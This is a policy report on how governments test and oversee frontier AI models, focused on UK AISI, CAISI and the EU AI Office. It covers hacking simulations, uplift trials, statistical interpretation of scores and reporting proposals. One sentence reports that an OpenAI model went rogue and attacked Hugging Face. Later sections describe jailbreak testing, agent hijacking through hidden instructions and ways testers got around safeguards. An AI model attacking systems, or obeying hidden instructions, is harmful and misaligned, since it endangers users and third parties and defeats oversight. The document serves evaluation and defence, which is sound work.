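# How governments evaluate new AI capabilities and respond to them, including proposals for mandatory reporting

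## What governments need to know about new AI models, and who finds out

Governments evaluate new AI models to learn whether the models can endanger the public, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They focus mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies, mostly American, build these models. Governments set up the first public bodies dedicated to this testing in late 2023. In the United States and Britain, developers let these bodies test their models under voluntary agreements, and much of the current debate is about whether the law should require them to do so.

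The developer is the first to see a model's abilities but does not fully choose them. Engineers train the model on enormous quantities of text, code and other data rather than programming each ability, then test it to find out what it has learned. A model that has learned to write good software may also be good at attacking it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that people often learn of a capability only after training has ended, or even after release, and that until recently governments heard of a new cutting-edge model when its maker announced it or volunteered advance notice.

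The danger from a new model can also start before its public release. A company can use the model itself, to write code or run experiments, before outsiders know that it exists, which specialists call internal deployment. During that time, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers from training that make up the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A stolen model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can then run on a cluster of a few.

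### Detecting, judging, responding

To deal with a dangerous capability, a government has to detect it, judge how serious it is, and respond. Each task requires different information, as a case from the spring of 2026 illustrates.

In April of that year, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* gives that count. Anthropic at first let only a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies use the model, then extended access to 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

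Detection required knowing that this model could find such flaws, and which tools and how much computing time it had when it did. Anthropic had all of this information, and outsiders learned of it because the company chose to tell them.

An official needs much more than a count of flaws to judge how serious this is. They would want to know how many of the flaws matter, whether the model can turn one into a working attack, and whether it can do so for someone with no training. They would also want to know how much more that person could do with the model than with older models or ordinary hacking tools. Evaluators call this difference uplift. Some of this information comes only from hands-on access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. The developer cannot supply other information, such as intelligence on which hostile groups are looking for such tools.

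To respond, officials need to know who maintains each piece of flawed software, how long a repair takes, who already has access to the model, how soon a competitor will have an equivalent, and which officials have the legal authority to act. The US government responded piecemeal. White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

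Doing the first two tasks well does not guarantee the third. The government's testing office seems to have examined the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a contest for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the evaluations apparently mattered little.

### Four kinds of document

Proposals for new rules often run together four things that a government might receive.

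A capability report describes something dangerous that a model can do, whether or not anyone has come to harm. An incident report describes something harmful, or nearly harmful, that has happened. Mythos's discovery of software flaws would belong in a capability report. Three months later, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and models. That attack would belong in an incident report.

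*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by Chinese and British academics, defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. Even a strict reporting law based on that definition would not have required Anthropic to disclose what Mythos could do. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries covered in the report had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would miss confidential channels.

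A test result might be used as evidence in either kind of report. It records what a model did under stated conditions, such as how many hacking exercises it completed with a given set of tools and time limit. It does not establish whether the public is in danger, and a poor score may mean only that the testers did not bring out the model's full abilities.

An auditor examines the company, checking whether it ran the tests it claims to have run, kept proper records and followed its own published safety rules. A developer that followed its procedures could pass an audit even if its model was dangerous, and one with chaotic procedures could still file an accurate capability report. Even careful writers use testing and auditing interchangeably. CSIS, discussing what American states require, begins with "third-party model evaluations" and a few sentences later says that California makes "third-party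 auditing" optional.

Who tests an AI model matters as much as what they test for. British and American government staff test models, but only when the developer agrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select.

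### Compute thresholds

A law about dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, ideally before anyone has trained them. Legislators can't use capability, the natural criterion, because nobody knows a model's capabilities at that stage. They have instead used the number of arithmetic operations that training will take, which a developer can estimate in advance. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The count is a total, not a speed, although many accounts, including CSIS's, describe it as operations "per second".

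For the usual type of language model a rough formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP, the figure that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted in 2023 and several American state bills later used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Belfield puts GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

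Belfield defends the compute threshold on practical grounds. Only a few companies can afford training runs of this size, perhaps once or twice a year each, so the rule doesn't affect anyone else. It also applies before the model exists, when there is nothing yet to test.

A training-compute threshold becomes less reliable as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the European line of 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate and in about seven months at the fastest. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which training compute does not capture. The EU can partly address these problems by designating smaller models individually. Trump's order of June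 2026 drops the compute figure and relies on a secret test of hacking ability.

### The public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has no regulatory powers, and developers give it access by agreement, but it has money, technical staff and close ties to other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, but none found by its American counterpart.

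That counterpart, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly everything written about it so far calls it CAISI.

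CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). No company or agency is legally required to act on its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, between a sixth and an eighth of UK AISI's, depending on whether the comparison uses figures from Transformer or the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and double its funding.

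CAISI's standing within the government is unsettled. White House officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model, so publication has not stopped entirely. In November the Associated Press found that the office had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that it was reporting informally to the White House.

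The June executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, a central part in the government's oversight of frontier models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the NSA's director now decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified measure of their cyber capabilities. The order gives the NSA no power to license or block a model, and a developer may decline to hand one over before release. However, Breaking Defense (2026) interprets the order as not allowing developers to opt out of the benchmarking. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. Critics object to the secrecy, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability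 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the question of who will learn what the evaluations conclude.

Unlike its counterparts, the EU AI Office, which the European Commission created in early 2024, has legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission, working through the Office, can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model and, since August 2026, fine them. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office.

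An international network links these institutes. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Belfield's list from that September has ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, plus the EU AI Office. It has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Its members, which do not include China, compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot require developers or member states to do anything.

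### The 2021 case for standing monitoring

The argument that governments should do this work predates all of the institutes. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, then at Anthropic, cited facial recognition and deepfakes as technologies that had caught governments off guard after years of visible research. Officials gathered information by convening experts when a problem came up, which was too slow. The paper proposed that governments track AI continuously, as they already tracked inflation and road traffic.

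Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. They proposed that governments measure and monitor systems already in use, checking for bias and unreliability, as well as capabilities still in research, using benchmark scores, publication counts and the amounts of data and computing power behind new results. If monitoring showed offensive uses of AI in computer security developing faster than defensive ones, for example, a government could fund defence. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems and a national record of harms from AI. In their view, outside researchers could do part of the work, but government should set the objectives and keep the core data.

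In a footnote, they said that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see and should not seek privileged access to company information. That was workable while much of the field's progress appeared in open papers and public benchmarks, but it leaves governments unable to examine a model that no customer has used. They did allow that security monitoring might involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats. Current proposals for mandatory reporting go well beyond this.

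Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored them, the knowledge gap between companies and the state would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and lawmakers would rush. The Mythos episode fits this prediction fairly well. The White House drafted an order with a 90-day review period, called off the signing in late May, and issued a 30-day version on 2 June. But the United States already had a monitoring body by then, and it did not prevent the rush.

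### Where the positions divide

There are four main positions on what the law should require. Advocates of voluntary cooperation argue that developers will give officials what they need under agreements, and that legal requirements would slow useful work and help foreign rivals. Advocates of compulsory reporting would require developers to tell the government when they find a dangerous capability, but would let them decide whether to release the model. Advocates of compulsory testing want the government, or evaluators it approves, to examine frontier models before release and have the power to block them. Others would prevent such models from being trained at all because, as Barnett argues, once a model exists it may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone.

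People choose among these approaches partly by how they weigh safety against progress and liberty, and partly by what they believe about three factual questions. The first is whether tests work. If tests regularly miss a model's abilities, a power to block release rests on weak evidence, and a clean result may falsely reassure people. The second is whether developers report what they find. A legal duty to report adds little if they already do, and may achieve little if they can evade it. The third is whether governments can act before a capability spreads to other companies or to attackers. If they can't, a warning is of little use, whether developers gave it under an agreement or because the law required it.

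## How government evaluators test a new model

Government evaluators start with a harm that officials want to prevent and choose tasks that represent it. They then obtain the model, get its best performance on those tasks, and compare the results with those of human experts or other models. From this they reach a judgement about the model. UK AISI, for example, has built a simulated company network to test hacking ability and has published its results.

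### From a threat to a report

A threat such as "criminals will use AI to break into companies" is too vague to test. Testers have to decide who the attacker is, what that person already has and what they want. UK AISI assumed an attacker who already has a foothold inside a company and wants full control of its network. Its specialists broke the attack into 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to a complete takeover, and built a simulated network called "The Last Ones" where a model could attempt them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

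The number of steps a model completes also serves as a score, since a model that gets stuck at step 20 has shown more capability than one that gets stuck at step 5. But later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, according to the technology news site TechInformed, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

Testers then need access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, they can run it themselves, as CAISI, the American testing centre, did when it downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). For a closed or unreleased model, they depend on the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, testers send the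 model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal workings and retrain it. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss an ability, but it also gives them more confidential information that could leak.

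The time evaluators get with a model also varies. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They give it tools, adjust their instructions and allow it plenty of computing time. They also try to keep its safeguards from hiding what it can do. CAISI tested three American models with the developers' outer filters switched off, though the models kept the tendency to refuse that they had learned in training. Small details affect the score. When CAISI left out a short set of formatting instructions that GLM-5.2's developer recommends for mathematics, the model's results fell by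 5 to 10 per cent.

A model's score depends on how much computing time it gets, which UK AISI measures in tokens. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so UK AISI expects it would do better with more. A published score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of the most the model can do.

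A computer can grade a question with one right answer, but a long task is harder to grade because a model may get the right result by a bad method. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, gave the example of a model asked to book a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists would not notice a serious mistake the model made while booking it.

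Evaluators also need to interpret test scores statistically. In February 2026 NIST published guidance that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its probable accuracy on all similar questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the two can differ and require different calculations. An official worried about real attacks needs the probable accuracy on all similar questions, but tables of test scores usually give the accuracy on the fixed set.

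Evaluators often compare a model with people. In UK AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks, testers timed human experts on over a third and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Those estimates may be too high or too low, and a different expert might have been faster.

A score is more useful for a decision once someone has set the threshold that matters. Developers set thresholds in their own safety policies, and in the United States the NSA's classified cyber benchmark determines which models the June 2026 executive order covers. Governments seldom state in their published evaluations that a model has crossed a threshold. UK AISI described Mythos Preview's abilities instead, judging it at least capable of attacking small and weakly defended company systems once given network access. CAISI mostly ranks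 models against each other, which shows officials whether a new model is ahead of those already in use, but not whether any of them is safe.

Evaluators share the results with the developer, which can fix problems before release, and with other parts of government. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members in March 2026 were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), one of the taskforce's purposes is to pass findings to the national security agencies. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns what it learns into advice for businesses.

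Governments decide separately whether to publish the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should disclose enough for readers to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. By contrast, the Associated Press found that the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing, and that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

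### Question sets and expert probing

The cheapest test is a set of questions that measures what a model knows. Most of the cost is in paying specialists to write and check the questions, which testers can then put to any number of models. According to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the network of national AI institutes calls this automated evaluation when the marking needs no human judgement, and another language model often does the marking.

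A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be put to good or bad use. The company Scale AI developed it in partnership with the American centre and announced it in October 2026. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models also tended to answer even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

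Scale keeps the questions private because developers may train on published tests, deliberately or not, and the scores then overstate ability. A Scale researcher said the aim was partly to learn how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model. A question set can't measure that directly because it tests the model alone, and a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or fail to carry it out.

Question sets also cover only what their writers thought to ask about. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist works with the model for hours or days and follows up whatever looks promising. This takes a lot of expert time, and because specialists work differently, evaluators can't easily compare results across models. But it can reveal things that no fixed test would. In 2025 CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates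 a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances an attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

### Long tasks and simulated networks

Much of the concern about hacking is that a model might do it by itself. To test this, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, then leave it to plan and act as an agent. UK AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must get past a system's defences to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise needs its own self-contained computer environment, and on the harder ones the institute runs a model five times with up to 50 million tokens a run. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level exercise. A year later Mythos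 Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, UK AISI found.

Each exercise tests one skill in isolation, but an actual intrusion requires dozens of actions in the right order. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step test. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then supplied a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. UK AISI published that result in May and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10.

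It would be natural to say that Mythos Preview became twice as good within a few weeks. Ten attempts are too few to support this. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with an observed result:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For the April version's 3 successes in 10, the formula gives about 11 to 60 per cent, and the true success rate might be anywhere in that range. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31 to 83 per cent.

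The two ranges overlap a good deal. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Other evidence does suggest that the model improved. The April version could not complete UK AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

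Before April 2026 no model had completed the attack from start to finish, so one success in ten attempts would have been enough to show that a model now could. But an evaluator who saw ten failures could not safely conclude that the ability was absent, because a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests.

Even an uncertain success rate can matter to officials, because attackers can try again. At a true rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 43 per cent at the bottom of the April range and about 99 per cent at the top. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. That holds in The Last Ones, where nobody is defending the network and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In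 a well-run company, the first failure might lead staff to shut the attacker out.

More attempts would narrow the range, but testers would need 80 to 100 to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points either way. That would take up to 10 billion tokens for each model if every attempt used its full token budget. Testers would still know only how the model performs on this one network. UK AISI says its results do not show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans to add active defenders to future tests.

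### Trials with people

To assess the risk of biological weapons, evaluators need to know how much a model helps a person in a laboratory, since it can't work there by itself. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without the model and compare how the groups perform. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects. These trials are slow and expensive because they need volunteers, supervision and, for biology, weeks of laboratory work.

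*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the plan they registered in advance, the researchers' main question was whether the AI group would complete the core sequence of tasks more often.

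Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

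The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, rather than the actual four, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The models also date from more than a year before the present debate, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Because a trial like this takes a summer to run and several more months to analyse, its results will nearly always apply to models that developers have already replaced.

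American officials are still working out how to run such studies. On 24 November 2026 the centre released a draft guide for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft and gave 22 February as the deadline for comments. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

### Tests of safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of what gets through. To test these protections, evaluators leave them on and try to get around them. A failed safeguard matters most when the model has a dangerous ability, so the results can only be interpreted alongside those of a capability test.

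CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a fairly full example. Testers gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then using the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording meant to make a model comply. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the jailbreak. Testers then gave it ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software but did not state a malicious purpose, and it never refused. The first result alone would have made the model seem much safer than the second suggests. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested.

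This kind of test takes little work because evaluators can reuse the requests and public jailbreaks. It covers only attacks that work through the wording of a prompt. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so a user with some skill can run a private copy and remove its refusals. CAISI therefore describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The centre also tests for agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model is handling for its user. The user is the victim rather than the attacker. None of the 31 public methods that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that generated new methods needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American models.

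### What CAISI has published

In September 2025, CAISI released the first of its recent public evaluations, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It covered the models' ability, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", the trade news site MeriTalk reported. According to NIST, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

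In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It called the model the most capable Chinese model it had assessed and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

To compare models in this way, CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method adapted from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that success on a hard task counts for more. The centre sets the scale so that an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 per cent. Evaluators can then find when leading American models had the same score as the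 new Chinese one and express the gap in months, which is easier for officials to understand than a difference in points.

The report on GLM-5.2 shows what such a summary leaves out. The Beijing company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published the assessment on 17 July. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These are some of the scores behind the summary, in per cent:

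| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
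| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All four models score above 90 per cent on the science and mathematics questions, so these tests can no longer distinguish between them. GLM-5.2 scores about half as much as the two strongest models on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. A government that relied on public tests would have had trouble checking the company's claim.

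CAISI and UK AISI jointly produced the latest published assessment, which covers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes released preliminary findings on 23 July, so officials could read them before anyone could download the model. Testing this early meant a narrower evaluation. CAISI (2026) explains that the institutes ran only a selection of hacking evaluations because of how the model was hosted, and that the estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

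Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that test, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished in 1 of 10 attempts (Wilson interval about 2 to 40 per cent). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

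GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this assessment but 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report of the same month. The difference is larger than the centre's stated margin of error, probably because the testers changed something in the set-up. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

All four evaluations concern Chinese models whose weights were public or soon would be. CAISI can test a published model without permission, and the findings suit an administration that wants to show an American lead. The public learns much less about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models, whose scores appear in these reports mainly for comparison.

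### Testing across countries

Two institutes arranged the joint work on Kimi K3 between themselves. The wider network of institutes, which Britain currently coordinates, runs exercises mainly to improve the tests themselves. If institutes test the same model in different ways, they may reach different results, and a developer could then quote whichever it preferred.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led one exercise that examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names nine participants, every member of the network except the United States. The same three countries led a later exercise, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), that tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks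 of sensitive information. Agents are harder to test consistently because the tools and instructions each institute supplies become part of what it is testing.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers automated tests and is meant to support the outside evaluators on whom businesses and governments will rely, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). After an earlier meeting, UK AISI reported that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and filters around a model, but had not settled how. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the agency's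 own draft guide to automated tests, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Following capabilities between releases

An evaluation describes one version of one model on one date. Officials who plan budgets or draft laws also want to know where capabilities are heading.

UK AISI's main tool for this is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute assigns a human completion time to each of its shorter hacking tasks, records how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, and estimates the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. UK AISI has repeated the calculation for successive leading models and found that the horizon doubles within months.

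The results in this trend can be compared over time only because testers hold the conditions fixed. UK AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for the simulated network, and acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Evaluators need the limit to compare a model with last year's but should remove it to find the worst a model could do, and the institute runs separate tests for these two purposes.

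UK AISI's collection also has too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks in it would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It is building harder tests, but until they are ready, the trend will be least certain for the models officials are most worried about.

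UK AISI gathers measurements from several fields in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first edition, published in December 2025, tracked safeguards as well as abilities. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was taking longer. For biological misuse, the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

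The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, takes a broader and slower approach. Its *AI Capability Indicators*, from June 2025, rate AI on nine scales of human ability, including language, problem-solving, social interaction and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth matches the full range of human performance. Experts judged the systems of the time to be at the second or third level on every scale. The scales are meant for ministries thinking about education and employment. Their five levels are too broad to show the kind of change that took a model from failing a simulated attack to completing it.

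Officials have reason to watch how much AI research AI can do itself, since a developer that automated its own research might produce new capabilities faster than anyone could test them. One way to measure this is to give models and human researchers the same problems. *RE-Bench* (2024), from the research non-profit METR, did this with seven tasks in AI research engineering. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. People made better use of extra time, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. These figures are well out of date, but they show why a comparison at a single time limit can mislead.

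Another way is to look at how much of the companies' code models write, how many of their experiments models carry out, and how often people have to step in. This is closer to what officials want to know. But only the developers have these records, and an outside evaluator can't reproduce them by testing a model.

UK AISI's experience with the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests that officials should test later versions of a model even when its name hasn't changed. The institute observed that these versions can noticeably change its estimates of what frontier AI can do. It would have recorded the April result and missed the improvement that followed if a rule had called for only one evaluation at release.

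## The case for voluntary cooperation

The Trump administration's policy is voluntary cooperation, which a developer can refuse without penalty. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress take a similar position, and in 2024 both opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation in practice. Labour promised binding rules for developers of the largest models before taking office in 2024, but UK AISI still gets its access by agreement.

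### Why developers might share more without a legal duty

A law can require a company to file a document or hand over a copy of a model. Good testing also depends on help that is harder to write into law, such as providing a version without safeguards, advising on the right settings, or answering questions the same day. Developers have given this kind of help voluntarily. For example, Anthropic gave UK AISI a later version of Mythos Preview to test.

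Advocates of voluntary cooperation fear that penalties would make companies less forthcoming. If a report could lead to a fine or a blocked launch, a company has reason to let its lawyers write it and to interpret "dangerous" narrowly. It might also avoid tests that would give it something to report. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The European Union is the obvious comparison, but the Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2026.

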